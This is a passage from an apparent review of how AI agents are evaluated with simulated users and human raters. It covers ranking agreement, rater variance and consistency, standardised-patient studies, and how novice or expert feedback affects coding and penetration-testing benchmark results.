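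The reference ranking has weaknesses too. It is based on real users' reactions in about 1,000 separate sessions per agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified these reactions as acceptance, correction and so on. It also classified the simulated users' reactions, so any bias it has could affect both rankings and make them look more alike.

### The right order and the right scores

A simulated user that is equally lenient with every agent inflates every score but still ranks the agents correctly. The ranking can also be wrong when every score looks right, because errors too small to detect in any one score can reorder agents that are nearly level.

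In *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) tested both properties on AI companions, chatbots that offer emotional support. An ordinary simulated user tends to reveal everything it is asked about, so a companion can do well just by asking many questions. To prevent this, the researchers made what the simulated user reveals depend on how the companion behaves.

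Each simulated user has a list of things it might say, divided into surface facts, feelings and deep vulnerabilities. At first it can reveal only facts. If the companion accurately names a feeling without judging it or rushing to give advice, the user can also reveal feelings. It can reveal deep vulnerabilities only if the companion keeps this up and then responds well to something the user has confided. A judgmental remark or a lecture moves the user back one step. The user may never mention some items, even when it is allowed to reveal them.

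Oddly, under these rules, a bland reply from the companion at the highest level of trust moves the user back three steps, which is further than a lecture would.

The researchers then ran 12 companions with several versions of the simulated user and compared the results with a published leaderboard. They required a rank correlation of at least 0.95 and no detectable change in any companion's score.

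| Simulated user | Rank correlation with the leaderboard | Companions' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Larger trained model (122 billion parameters) | 0.993 | No detectable change |
| Smaller trained model (35 billion parameters) | 0.853 | No detectable change |
| GPT-5.1 with a prompt | 0.972 | All rose by 0.521 points |

With 12 systems, a correlation of 0.993 means that two neighbours swapped places and the rest stayed where they were. Rerunning the original simulator with a new random seed gave 0.986, or two such swaps, so the larger model matched the leaderboard as well as could be expected. It was the only candidate to pass the tests of both ranking and scores. GPT-5.1 passed the ranking test, but its scores would not be comparable with earlier ones. The smaller model failed on ranking, although its scores were close enough to pass.

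This agreement is weak evidence about real users, because the leaderboard itself came from a simulated user and a model judge. Liu and colleagues did compare a related Chinese version with people. Raters saw a real conversation and two possible next messages, and they mistook the simulator's message for the real person's in 37.8% of 360 judgments, clearly below the 50% expected if they couldn't tell the difference. In real conversations, people tended to reveal deeper material after the companion had earned it, but the rules did not reliably predict how much they would reveal in total.

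### Comparing search systems

*AUTOSIM* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) compares a simulated user's ratings with human judgments. The simulated user talks to a search system and rates the passages the system finds. The researchers built 12 search systems, ranked them by these ratings, and compared the ranking with one based on relevance judgments from NIST, the US standards agency.

On the 2023 collection of questions, τ was 0.66, so the two rankings disagreed about roughly 11 of the 66 pairs of systems. The 95% interval was 0.30 to 0.90, or about 23 to 3 disagreements. On the 2024 and 2025 collections, τ was 0.91, with an interval of 0.73 to 1.00. Among the six most similar systems in 2023, τ was only 0.33, which could be due to chance. The test was least dependable for similar systems, which is usually where evaluators need one most.

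When Zerhoudi and colleagues removed the description of the person from the prompt, agreement with NIST did not fall. The ranking came from the model's ability to recognise a relevant passage, not from acting like a user.

More realistic queries did, however, improve the scores. The default simulated user wrote long, polite requests, and no prompt made its messages hard to distinguish from real ones. The researchers then trained a small model on real queries. A classifier could no longer tell its messages from people's, and three human annotators each identified the simulated user in only 4 to 11 of 30 attempts. Guessing would give about 15, so the annotator who got only 4 right probably noticed a difference but mistook it for a sign of a real person.

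The researchers ran each simulator's queries through a search engine and scored the results from 0 to 1. On the 2024 collection, real users' queries scored 0.016. The default simulator's queries scored 0.136 higher, and a simulator instructed to be brief scored 0.087 higher. The trained simulator's score differed from real users' by 0.014, which is within the range of chance. Real users found nothing relevant on 86% of turns. On those turns, the default simulator found something relevant 57% of the time and the trained one 14%.

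A company that relied on the default simulator could therefore launch a search system that fails most of its users. The ranking of systems would not have revealed the problem, because both simulators produced the same ranking. On the 2023 collection, no simulator's scores were detectably too high, so the benefit of realism may be limited to hard questions. The "real" queries also came from the organisers of the search competition rather than from ordinary customers.

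### Satisfied with a failed task

Ratings that match people's perfectly can still mislead an evaluator who wants to know whether an agent does its job. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) asked three people to rate 150 conversations between agents and simulated customers from τ²-Bench. The raters did not know whether the agent had completed the task. They considered 40 conversations satisfying, but the agent had failed in 23 of those (57.5%), compared with 57.3% of all 150, so a good rating did not predict success.

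Forty conversations are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the correlation between satisfaction and success over all 150 was also slightly negative, at −0.147. This fits the weak association between participants' verdicts and the automatic score in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*. It also limits what the ranking test by Zhou and colleagues can show. Their reference ranking comes from users' reactions, so a simulator could reproduce it perfectly and still not show which agent completes the most tasks.

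A model judge did better when it could see the company's policy and the agent's actions. Bodhwani and colleagues used one to rank 25 agents, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking by actual success. But most of those agents had widely different success rates, and for such pairs the judge preferred the worse agent less than 1% of the time. When the success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, it preferred the worse agent in 31% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

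Averaging four judges' scores left the error rate at 31%, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. Skipping pairs when the judge's scores were too close cut errors to 14.8% of the remaining pairs. This is a simple precaution for a developer choosing between two similar versions of an agent, although the skipped pairs will need a better test.

### More lifelike simulators

Researchers have tried to make simulated users more realistic by describing them better, by learning from recorded sessions, and by giving them private opinions. These efforts improved the dialogue more often than they improved the evaluation.

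SimulatorArena, which Dou, Galley and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives each simulated user a fixed profile of a real person. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, its rankings correlate at about 0.70 with human judgments. It also came first for ranking agreement in the comparison of six simulators. These results are fairly good evidence that it is useful for evaluation, but they don't show how much the profiles contributed, and in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, adding a persona to the prompt lowered the User-Sim Index.

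*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) presents CUE, a system that learns a description of a user from a recorded session. CUE converts the session into a list of numbers that represents the user's style and behaviour, then converts the numbers into plain instructions. An evaluator can add these instructions to the prompt of any model, along with example messages from similar sessions. CUE can also create new simulated users by generating new lists of numbers.

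The researchers tested CUE against human sessions from the study behind *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*. With all three models they tried, it made the dialogue harder for a model judge to tell from human dialogue. Its effect on the agent's success rate was mixed:

| Model playing the customer | Gap from the human success rate, no persona | Gap with newly generated CUE users |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 points | 32 points |
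| GPT-5.4 mini | 9 points | 10 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 21 points | 12 points |

More realistic dialogue came with a better estimate for one model, a similar one for another and a worse one for the third. CUE did better than most other persona methods, but an evaluator could not assume it would beat a plain prompt. Every session used the same agent, so the study cannot show whether CUE would rank agents correctly.

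*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that writes a private assessment before each message, including a thought and a rating from 1 to 5. It does this because users often keep their opinions to themselves. In the training conversations, only 14% of users' replies criticised the assistant and 1% praised it. Nobody had recorded what the real users were thinking, so the researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro to infer their assessments from the conversations.

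In SimulatorArena's data, the trained simulators' ratings correlated with real users' ratings at 0.38 to 0.40, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for prompted models of the same sizes. The improvement was clear for the two smaller models but could be chance for the largest. Training improved the simulators' judging as well as their dialogue, but a correlation of 0.40 is too low for their ratings to replace a particular person's.

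A version of the simulator trained to produce only a rating before each message was the best at criticising the assistant when real users had done so. Adding thoughts and other comments made its messages more lifelike but its criticism less well timed. The researchers also used the ratings to train an assistant. It did about as well as one trained with a separate judge and took less than half the computation to train. They did not test whether the simulators rank assistants correctly.

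### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test that evaluators can run before replacing human judges with a model, to see whether the replacement is justified. The test measures whether the model agrees with a group of people about as well as a member of the group does.

At least three people and the model label the same set of items. The evaluator sets one person aside and checks, for each item, whether the model or that person is closer to the remaining people's labels. If they are equally close, both get credit. The evaluator then repeats this for each other person.

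The model doesn't have to be as good as the person it replaces, because it is cheaper. The evaluator chooses an allowance, ε, for how much worse it can be. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 if the people are experts, whose time is expensive, and 0.1 if they are crowd workers. For each person, the hypotheses are:

null hypothesis: model's share of credit ≤ person's share − ε

alternative: model's share of credit > person's share − ε

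The model passes if the evaluator can reject the null hypothesis for at least half of the people after correcting for multiple comparisons.

Suppose three people and a model each decide whether 100 answers are acceptable. The model is compared with one of the people, Ana, by how closely each matches the other two. The model is closer on 10 answers, Ana is closer on 15, and they tie on 75. Counting ties for both, the model scores 0.85 and Ana scores 0.90. The evaluator chooses an allowance, ε, and tests the null hypothesis that the model trails Ana by at least that much. With ε = 0.1, the model is within the allowance by 0.05, but the standard error is also about 0.05, so the evaluator can't reject the null hypothesis. With ε = 0.2, the margin is three standard errors and the model wins this comparison. The result therefore depends on ε, which represents how much accuracy the evaluator is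 willing to give up for a lower cost.

Passing the test justifies using a model to label similar items as similar people would, but it does not show that those people's standard is a good one. In the study by Bodhwani and colleagues, one model's satisfaction ratings had a correlation of 0.85 with the human raters', about the same as the raters had with each other. That model might well pass the test, but its ratings would be as useless as the raters' for predicting success.

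The test can't justify using a model to give feedback during an evaluation. It requires everyone to label the same items, but conversations with different feedback providers diverge after the first reply. It also treats agreement as a sign of quality, but two teachers can give quite different hints that are equally helpful. Even a model whose comments resemble people's could help one agent more than another.

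A comparable test for feedback would have to measure the effects of the replies. Several people and the model could each give feedback in the same unfinished conversations, as in the MINT experiment with 113 trajectories, but with more than one agent. The evaluator could then check whether replacing a person with the model changes the agents' success rates or ranking more than replacing one person with another does.

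## Can one trained person give consistent feedback?

A team that wants human feedback may have only one suitable person, who must handle every session. That person's consistency depends partly on the job. It should be easier for a human executor, who only carries out instructions, to be consistent than for a teacher, who decides what to say about each mistake.

### Following instructions and adding nothing

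The chatbots of 2023 could suggest commands but could not run them. This made it hard to evaluate them on penetration testing, in which security professionals try to break into a system to find its weaknesses before criminals do. In *PENTESTGPT*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) had certified testers carry out the suggestions of three chatbots. Each chatbot received a description of a practice machine and proposed a step. The tester carried it out and sent back the result, and this continued until the chatbot reached the goal or got stuck.

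The testers had to follow instructions exactly, even when they saw a clear mistake, and report the results without comment. Deng and colleagues used experts so that nobody would misunderstand a correct instruction, but experts also have the most knowledge to hold back.

The testers still had to use that knowledge in two situations. When the chatbot asked for an action in a graphical program, the tester worked out how to do it and described each step and its result in words. When an instruction failed because it was meant for another version of a tool, the tester adjusted it. Both exceptions are reasonable, but two testers could describe the same screen differently, and a chatbot that often asks for graphical programs gets more of this help.

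GPT-4 completed 95 of the benchmark's 182 steps, Google's Bard completed 50, and GPT-3.5 completed 42. The testers' discretion is unlikely to explain GPT-4's lead, but it could easily explain the eight-step gap between Bard and GPT-3.5.

Isozaki, Shrestha and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Automated Penetration Testing*, objected that the earlier study had not clearly defined what the human could do. They pointed to a video in which a creator of PentestGPT, while demonstrating the tool, diagnosed a failure alone, chose the most useful part of an output for the tool to read, and wrote a script without consulting the tool. The video was not part of the evaluation, but it shows how naturally a skilled person fills the gaps in a model's instructions.

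Isozaki and colleagues wrote 25 rules for running their own benchmark of 152 tasks. For example, the model had five attempts for most steps, and the tester had to paste in the whole source of a web page instead of selecting the relevant part. If the model failed a task, the tester told it the correct command and result so the test could continue. Two researchers ran the benchmark, and they report that they sometimes had to add explicit rules before different testers acted the same way.

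The rules still left room for judgment. When the model listed several commands for gathering information, the person could choose one that would work. The person could also ask the model to clarify an unclear instruction without using up an attempt.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B completed 65 of the tasks (42.8%) and GPT-4o completed 52 (34.2%). Isozaki and colleagues suspect that human involvement helped Llama more, because its advice was more general and they often had to ask it what to do. Each question gave Llama another chance to be specific. The same people applied the same rules to both models, but the rules may have favoured the vaguer one, which would be a rater-by-system interaction. Each test ran only once. If the tasks were independent, the margin of error for the 8.6-point difference would be about 11 points, so Llama's lead could be due to the executors, chance or real ability.

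*Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) kept the executor in a later study but gave this person less to decide. The executor ran each command proposed by the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and returned the full output, including errors. A command could run for up to 30 minutes. The executor could stop it earlier only if its output showed a sustained pattern of failure, not because the strategy seemed unpromising.

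The researchers also had to decide when the model had stalled. They defined a stall as a period in which the model made no new finding and tried no meaningfully different approach, and they linked each verdict to the part of the transcript that supported it. The verdict is still a human judgment, but a colleague can check it afterwards. By contrast, if an executor silently corrects a command during the session, the transcript may show nothing unusual.

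Lovelace and colleagues compared this setup with a newer system, based on Claude Opus 4.8, that runs its own commands. The newer system solved all three practice machines, including two that the older one never finished. The comparison can't show whether replacing the person who ran the commands made a difference, because the model and most of the software changed too. But where software can safely carry out an agent's commands, an evaluator doesn't need to worry about how faithfully a person does it.

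### What cancels when one person handles every system

A teacher or user has far more freedom than an executor, so strict rules can't remove all the differences between people. A simple model shows which of these differences matter when one person handles every system:

score = system + rater severity + rater-by-system interaction + residual

The first term is the system's average score with all the raters who could have done the job. The residual covers everything else that varies from task to task, such as luck or a problem that happens to suit one system. If the same person tests systems A and B on the same tasks, the difference between their scores is:

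score of A − score of B = (A − B) + (interaction with A − interaction with B) + (residual of A − residual of B)

Severity has disappeared, but the interaction remains.

An experiment with image generators illustrates both points. Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, gave a generator different kinds of written plan and had a model judge score the resulting images from 0 to 2. They were interested only in differences between the plans, so a bias common to all the plans "cancels exactly". Four people also rated a sample of 168 images, and their strictness varied, with average scores ranging from 0.82 to 1.26. This variation doesn't bias the comparison if each person rates images from every kind of plan.

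A judge that favoured one kind of plan would distort comparisons between plans, so Xu and colleagues checked for this bias twice. They first compared the judge with the four people separately for each kind of plan and found no significant bias, but this check could only have detected a bias of about 0.45 points or more. Two people then scored images for 40 new prompts under four conditions. The judge scored images based on a short, correct description 0.38 points higher than images based on the generator's own longer reasoning, while the two people scored them only 0.03 points higher. The judge therefore seems to have favoured images based on the short description by about 0.35 points, which was too small a bias for the first check to detect. The researchers dropped their claim that the short description was better.

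The disagreement is 2.2 standard errors and the largest found in four comparisons, so it could still be chance. The judge was also a model, but a person can prefer one system's style too, and a check with too few examples would miss that preference in the same way.

### What one rater adds to the margin of error

Suppose k raters each handle both systems and share n tasks equally. If σ²(interaction) and σ²(residual) are the variances of the last two terms in the model, the variance of the measured difference between the systems is:

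variance = 2σ²(interaction) / k + 2σ²(residual) / n

The factor of 2 appears because each system has its own interaction and residual terms. Adding tasks reduces only the residual term, and adding raters reduces only the interaction term.

If the standard deviation is 5 percentage points for the interaction and 40 for the residual, one rater and 100 tasks give a variance of 2 × 25 + 2 × 1,600 / 100 = 82, and so a standard error of √82, or about 9.1 points. The 40 is realistic for pass-or-fail tasks, since a success rate of 80% gives exactly this figure. The 5 is only an assumption.

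| Raters | Tasks per system | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 9.1 points |
| 1 | 400 | 7.6 points |
| 1 | Unlimited | 7.1 points |
| 5 | 100 (20 for each rater) | 6.5 points |
| 5 | 400 (80 for each rater) | 4.2 points |

Splitting 100 tasks among five raters gives a more precise result than one rater could give with any number of tasks. It takes the same number of sessions as one rater doing all 100, so the extra work is in finding and training four more people.

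An evaluator with a single rater can estimate the residual from how scores vary across tasks, but can't distinguish the rater's preference for one system from a real difference between the systems. The evaluator would therefore report a standard error of 5.7 points instead of 9.1. If the two systems were equally good, an evaluator using a test at the usual 5% level would then wrongly conclude that one was better about 22% of the time.

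Having one person test both systems is much better than having a different person test each, because one person's severity cancels out when the systems are compared. If severity has a standard deviation of 10 points across people, using two people would raise the standard error of the difference between systems from 9.1 to 16.8.

### Drift, order and knowing which system is which

A reviewer's severity cancels out of a comparison between two systems only if it stays the same. Suppose a reviewer gets better at explaining mistakes, and this raises any system's success rate by 6 points between the first and second halves of the test. If the reviewer finishes with system A before starting on B, B scores 6 points higher because of the reviewer's improvement. Alternating between the systems gives both about the same share of the reviewer's early and late work.

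Alternating does not stop the reviewer from learning the tasks. After watching A fail a problem and then solve it, the reviewer knows the likely mistake and can warn B about it sooner. The evaluator can remove this advantage on average by choosing at random which system goes first on each task, unless one system makes better use of an experienced reviewer. Dividing the tasks so that no reviewer sees the same one twice avoids the problem, but severity then no longer cancels within each task, and the two systems may get tasks of different difficulty.

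A reviewer who knows which system is which may also expect more of one, and give it shorter hints or more patience. Hiding the systems' names helps only if the reviewer can't work out which is which. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026), experts saw three AI counsellors only as Moon, Star and Sun. But each label referred to the same counsellor throughout, so an expert who read several sets of transcripts could learn what to expect from Star. New labels for every set would prevent this, although a distinctive writing style could still identify a system.

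### How many experts make a reliable score?

The same study shows that two experts' scores can have little in common. Kiuchi and colleagues had language models play both counsellor and client in 18 Japanese sessions. Fifteen experts, most with at least ten years of counselling experience, rated the transcripts on five scales from 1 to 5. Each transcript received eight to ten ratings.

On four of the scales, including empathy and overall quality, the intraclass correlation for a single expert was between 0.20 and 0.26. At least 74% of the variation in individual ratings therefore came from something other than real differences between the sessions. On the fifth scale, which measured how well the counsellor handled a client's reasons for not changing, the correlation was only 0.03.

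The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliable the average of several raters will be. If ρ is the ICC for one rater, then:

reliability of the average of k raters = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

This is another form of the earlier formula for the ICC of an average. With nine raters and ρ = 0.20, it gives 1.8 / 2.6 = 0.69.

| Scales | One expert | Nine experts, by the formula | Published figure for the average |
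|---|---|---|---|
| The four more reliable scales | 0.20–0.26 | 0.69–0.76 | 0.79–0.84 |
| Handling reasons not to change | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

The published reliability figures for the average rating are higher because they are calculated for a panel of 15, although no transcript had more than ten ratings. Kiuchi and colleagues warn readers not to treat these figures as the reliability of the scores used in the study. For the four better scales, the formula implies that reaching a reliability of 0.75 takes 9 to 12 experts, and reaching 0.90 takes 26 to 36.

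A trained person may be more reliable than these figures suggest. The experts were experienced counsellors, but the researchers did not train them to apply the scales in the same way. In earlier studies that Kiuchi and colleagues cite, such training took about 40 hours, and agreement on some scales was still only fair. The simulated clients also rarely resisted the counsellor, so the experts had little evidence for judging the fifth scale.

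The ICC in this study measures agreement, so it counts differences in raters' severity as error. This makes 0.20 too low for a comparison in which one expert rates every system. How much too low is unclear, because the published figures don't separate severity from other errors.

Averages over the whole panel could still distinguish the counsellors. Two counsellors used the same model, one with detailed steps and the other with minimal instructions. When the researchers compared each expert's ratings of the two, the detailed version scored 0.80 points higher for overall quality, with a 95% interval from 0.44 to 1.16. A large enough panel can therefore provide good evidence about which counsellor is better, even when the experts disagree a great deal about individual sessions.

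Kiuchi and colleagues also had four language models score each transcript three times. The ICC for a single run ranged from 0.33 to 0.96. The models' ICC measures whether one model scores the same transcript consistently, while the experts' ICC measures whether different people agree, so these figures don't show that models are more reliable than experts. An expert rereading a transcript a month later might also give almost the same score, but the study did not test this. All four models rated overall quality more than a point higher than the panel did.

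### One person for the whole test or a new person for each task

Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* that when raters disagree on matters of opinion, using the majority verdict of several people can be worse than using one person per item. Their paper is about classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories, such as acceptable and offensive comments.

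In their subjective utility model, there is no single right answer, and a classifier's value is its average agreement with people drawn at random from the relevant population. The researchers prove that scoring the classifier against one randomly drawn rater per item gives an unbiased estimate of this value. If several ratings are available, the evaluator should score the classifier against each rater separately and average the scores.

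A majority vote gives a different result because it doesn't reflect the size of the majority. If 60% of people find a comment offensive and the classifier labels it offensive, the classifier agrees with 60% of people, but it agrees with the majority of a very large panel almost every time. Using the majority vote can even reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Imagine 100 comments, of which 60 each offend 55% of readers and the other 40 each offend 5%. The table shows how two crude filters would score.

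| Filter | Agreement with a randomly drawn reader | Agreement with the majority of a very large panel |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks every comment | 35% | 60% |
| Blocks nothing | 65% | 40% |

The first filter matches the narrow majority's view on 60 comments and differs from almost everyone's on the other 40. The second filter would serve most readers better.

This argument does not apply to every task. If a question has an objectively correct answer and a mistake is equally harmful whether or not it is obvious, Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring against the correct answer. If nobody knows the answer, they show that no panel size can guarantee the right score, and that a panel of three can rank two classifiers wrongly when a single rater would rank them correctly.

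The proof for "one rater at a time" also doesn't support having one person do the whole evaluation. It assumes that the evaluator draws a new rater for each item, so one person's peculiarities affect one item, not the whole score as they would if the same person judged everything. Choosing a single rater at random would give the right result on average over many such choices, but a real evaluation makes the choice only once. A colleague of the developers is not a random choice at all.

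In the earlier example, the standard error would be 5.7 points if 100 people each handled both systems on one task, compared with 9.1 if one person handled both systems on all 100 tasks. The number of sessions is the same, but the evaluator has to recruit and instruct 100 people, who may be less skilled than one trained person. These raters also have to represent the users the evaluator cares about. Resnick and colleagues point out that if a pool of raters differs systematically from the relevant population, the estimate is biased no matter how the evaluator combines the ratings.

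The reasoning about random draws also applies to feedback if the aim is to estimate how often a system succeeds with users in general. Using one person for every task samples only one of those users, whereas using a different person for each task gives a small sample of them.

Resnick and colleagues also measure a classifier by its rater equivalence, the smallest number of raters whose combined judgment would score as well as the classifier does. In one example, a single rater scores lower than the classifier and two raters score slightly higher, which gives a rater equivalence of 1.96. A poor method of combining the raters' judgments makes the human panel look weaker and the classifier stronger. Rater equivalence could be calculated for a stand-in model that only gives ratings, but not for one that writes hints, because there is no direct way to combine two people's hints into one.

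### Actors who play the same patient

Medical schools have long needed one person to treat many examinees alike. In a clinical exam, students move between rooms and examine standardised patients, actors trained to present the same case to every student. The actor's script states what to say at the start and what to reveal only if the student asks. When there are too many students for one actor, several actors play the same patient in parallel, which makes it possible to compare the actors.

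Baig, Beran and colleagues (2014), in *Accuracy of portrayal by standardized patients*, studied an exam in Canada that 142 doctors trained abroad took to qualify for further training. Four actors at the main site played each of four cases. Two physicians checked recordings of six encounters per actor, spread over the morning and afternoon, against the script. The table shows in how many of the six encounters each actor showed a given behavior. Each row has different actors.

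| Case and behaviour | Actor 1 | Actor 2 | Actor 3 | Actor 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain: fully conveyed the patient's worries at the start | 2 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Abdominal pain: revealed details of the main complaint without being asked | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Father's memory loss: had a suitable facial expression for questions about his memory | 6 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

In the abdominal pain case, the third of the four actors gave away the same kind of information every time, and the other three never did. That actor was consistent, but made part of the exam easier for one group of students.

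Baig and colleagues found no effect of the time of day, but with six encounters per actor they could have detected only a large change. The camera angle also made some faces hard to see, so part of the difference in facial expressions may come from the recordings. In earlier research that they summarise, accuracy did change over a day. It was lowest in the first sessions, improved by the fourth to sixth, and declined again after the seventh to tenth. If people who give feedback to AI systems follow the same pattern, an evaluator should discard a few practice sessions at the start and schedule breaks.

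A larger study, *Examination of standardized patient performance* (Erby, Roter and Biesecker, 2011), had similar results. In it, 177 genetic counsellors each met one of six actors, assigned at random. The actors presented 91% of the scripted points accurately in a pregnancy case and 89% in a cancer case. Each actor's performance was generally consistent over time, with some small but statistically significant changes. The actors also differed significantly from one another in accuracy, communication style and some aspects of the emotions they showed. Because the assignment was random, differences between the counsellors are unlikely to explain the differences between the actors.

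These differences can affect students' results. Colliver, Robbs and Vu (1991), in *Effects of using two or more standardized patients*, compared scores from checklists that the actors filled in themselves. Actors who played the same case produced significantly different scores more often than chance would explain, although there were few such differences. The researchers advised caution in using these scores to decide who passes. In *The utilization of simulated patients for teaching and learning*, a pharmacy student recalled an exam in which half the group found it obvious that the patient had Parkinson's disease, while the other half, who met another actor, could not tell. This is one student's memory, but it shows how an examinee's chance of finding the answer can depend on the actor's performance.

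*Fairness and objectivity of a multiple scenario objective structured clinical examination* found that giving students different versions of a case had little effect on their grades compared with the effect of the raters. It concludes that better agreement between raters would improve fairness more than giving every student the same version. In evaluations of AI systems, differences between raters may likewise cause more error than differences between tasks.

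The medical studies suggest that one trained person can present the same facts in much the same way many times, but that a second trained person will often present them differently. They do not show that one person can give consistent advice. An actor only has to remember a script, while someone reviewing an agent's work has to understand a new mistake each time and decide how much to explain. Evaluators should therefore probably expect a reviewer to be less accurate than the actors, who were about 90% accurate.

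Using one actor for every student also hides that actor's habits. If the actor who revealed too much had played the abdominal pain case for everyone, all the students would have had the same advantage. The exam would have looked fair but tested less of their ability to ask questions.

Baig and colleagues recommend stronger training for the actors and constant monitoring during an exam. An evaluator can similarly monitor a single reviewer by saving 20 unfinished conversations and asking the reviewer to reply to them at both the start and end of the evaluation. If the later replies reveal more of the solution, the reviewer's standard has drifted.

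The evaluator needs at least one other person to find out whether the reviewer favours one system, and a small trial is not enough. Suppose the reviewer and a colleague each test both systems on 20 tasks, and the evaluator compares system A's lead in the reviewer's results with its lead in the colleague's. With the residual of 40 points from the earlier example, the difference between the two leads has a standard error of about 18 points. With 200 tasks each, the standard error would still be nearly 6 points, so the evaluator could detect a strong preference but not a slight one.

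## What changes when feedback comes from people of different expertise?

Reviewers can differ in expertise as well as strictness. An expert may give more useful feedback than a novice, which raises the scores of the systems under test. Experts also disagree, so a score can depend on which expert the evaluator hired. Researchers have studied the usefulness of expert feedback in programming, with language models playing novices and experts. They have studied disagreement among experts in mental health, where real clinicians rated chatbots' replies.

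### Simulated novices and experts

Han, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *CONVCODEWORLD*, gave models 1,140 Python problems and up to ten rounds of feedback on each. Their main comparison covers 17 models from 2023 and 2024. Every round of feedback includes whether the code compiles, which here means it has no basic errors such as bad syntax. The feedback can also include test results (none, the first three tests or all of them) and a written comment (none, a novice's or an expert's), making nine combinations.

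GPT-4o writes both the novice and the expert feedback. As a novice, it mostly restates the compiler and test output in plain words, sometimes guessing at the cause. As an expert, it is also given the reference solution and compares it with the model's code.

The instructions for GPT-4o include sample comments on a program that should sort numbers in ascending order but sorts them in descending order. The novice pastes in the error message, notices the wrong order and suspects there is a simpler way. The expert identifies the comparison to reverse, recommends Python's built-in sorting function and explains why it is faster. The reference solution uses only that function.

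The table shows the percentage of problems solved within ten rounds, averaged over the 17 models.

| Automatic feedback | No comment | Novice comment | Expert comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler only | 37.5 | 37.5 | 79.5 |
| Compiler and first three tests | 43.0 | 47.1 | 79.0 |
| Compiler and all tests | 46.2 | 54.2 | 79.9 |

Without test results, novice comments made no difference, probably because the code nearly always compiled and the novice had nothing to report. With all the test results, the comments added 8 points on average. GPT-4 and GPT-4o gained only 2 points each, while several weaker models gained more than 10. Han and colleagues infer that strong models can work out a correction from the raw test results, but weaker ones need someone to put the results into words.

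Expert comments more than doubled the success rate when there were no tests. With expert comments, test results made almost no difference, as the average stayed between 79% and 80% in all three rows.

Expert comments helped some models more than others, which changed the models' ranking. With compiler messages and novice comments, GPT-4o solved 50.8% of the problems and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, a much smaller model, solved 35.2%. When expert comments replaced the novice ones, they solved 82.3% and 82.8%, respectively. When the models also received all the test results, replacing the novice with the expert reversed the order of 20 of the 136 pairs of models.

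Eight of those reversals involve Qwen1.5 32B, which solved 75.9% of the problems with expert comments alone but only 57.1% when it also received all the test results. The 72-billion-parameter version improved slightly, from 84.4% to 87.2%. Han and colleagues suspect that several kinds of feedback at once distract weaker models.

Training can also suit a model to one kind of reviewer. ReflectionCoder is a version of DeepSeek-Coder trained further on test results with novice-style explanations. With that kind of feedback, the 6.7-billion-parameter ReflectionCoder solved 50.4% of the problems and the original model solved 48.2%, a gap that could be chance. With an expert's comments and the same test results, the original solved 83.1% and ReflectionCoder 78.9%. A developer who tested only with novice feedback might conclude that the extra training had helped, or at least done no harm.

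### More detail from the same teacher

*RECODE-H* (Miao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) used harder tasks and newer models. Its 102 tasks come from published papers, mostly in AI. In each task, the model writes a missing part of the study's code. It gets up to ten rounds of feedback at one of five levels, each of which adds something to the level before it. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

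| Level | What the feedback adds | Average of seven models | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The fact that the code failed, and the log | 14.6 | 29.4 | 14.7 | 10.8 |
| 1 | A brief description of the error | 27.0 | 45.1 | 24.5 | 26.5 |
| 2 | Why the error occurred | 38.2 | 55.9 | 33.3 | 43.1 |
| 3 | How to correct it, in words | 43.3 | 63.7 | 33.3 | 49.0 |
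| 4 | The correct code | 58.5 | 71.6 | 48.0 | 70.6 |

OpenAI's o4-mini writes the comments and has the reference code at every feedback level. The levels therefore differ in how much information the comments reveal, whereas in the study by Han and colleagues the novice usually knows less than the expert. A human novice could not reliably give level 2 feedback, and a human expert in a hurry might give only level 1.

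Miao and colleagues emphasise the step from level 0 to level 1, which brought the largest average increase in the share of tests passed. The share of tasks completed, however, rose more at the final step (15 points) than at the first (12 points). A brief diagnosis seems to get much of the code working, but many models need to see the solution before their code passes every test.

DeepSeek-V3.1 completed four fewer tasks than Claude Sonnet 4 at level 0 but 23 more at level 4, a lead too large to be due to chance. Miao and colleagues used GPT-5 to check whether the models had acted on the comments, and found that Claude did so in 82% of cases at level 1 but only 68% at level 3. DeepSeek's rate rose from 75% to 88% over the same levels. The result is a rater-by-system interaction, in which a detailed reviewer's feedback would favour DeepSeek even if the reviewer treated both models identically.

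Extra attempts can make up for some missing expertise. When Miao and colleagues allowed 15 rounds, GPT-5 completed 77.9% of the tasks with level 1 feedback, more than it had completed in ten rounds with level 4 feedback. The difference between levels 3 and 4 shrank to 0.9 percentage points (96.3% and 97.2%). Expertise will therefore appear to matter more in evaluations that set a low limit on attempts.

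### Does a model with the answer resemble an expert?

A human programmer who reviews faulty code usually has to find the fault first, and test results help with that. The simulated expert in the study by Han and colleagues can find the fault by comparing the code with the correct solution, so it needs test results much less. This probably explains why they added so little to the expert comments.

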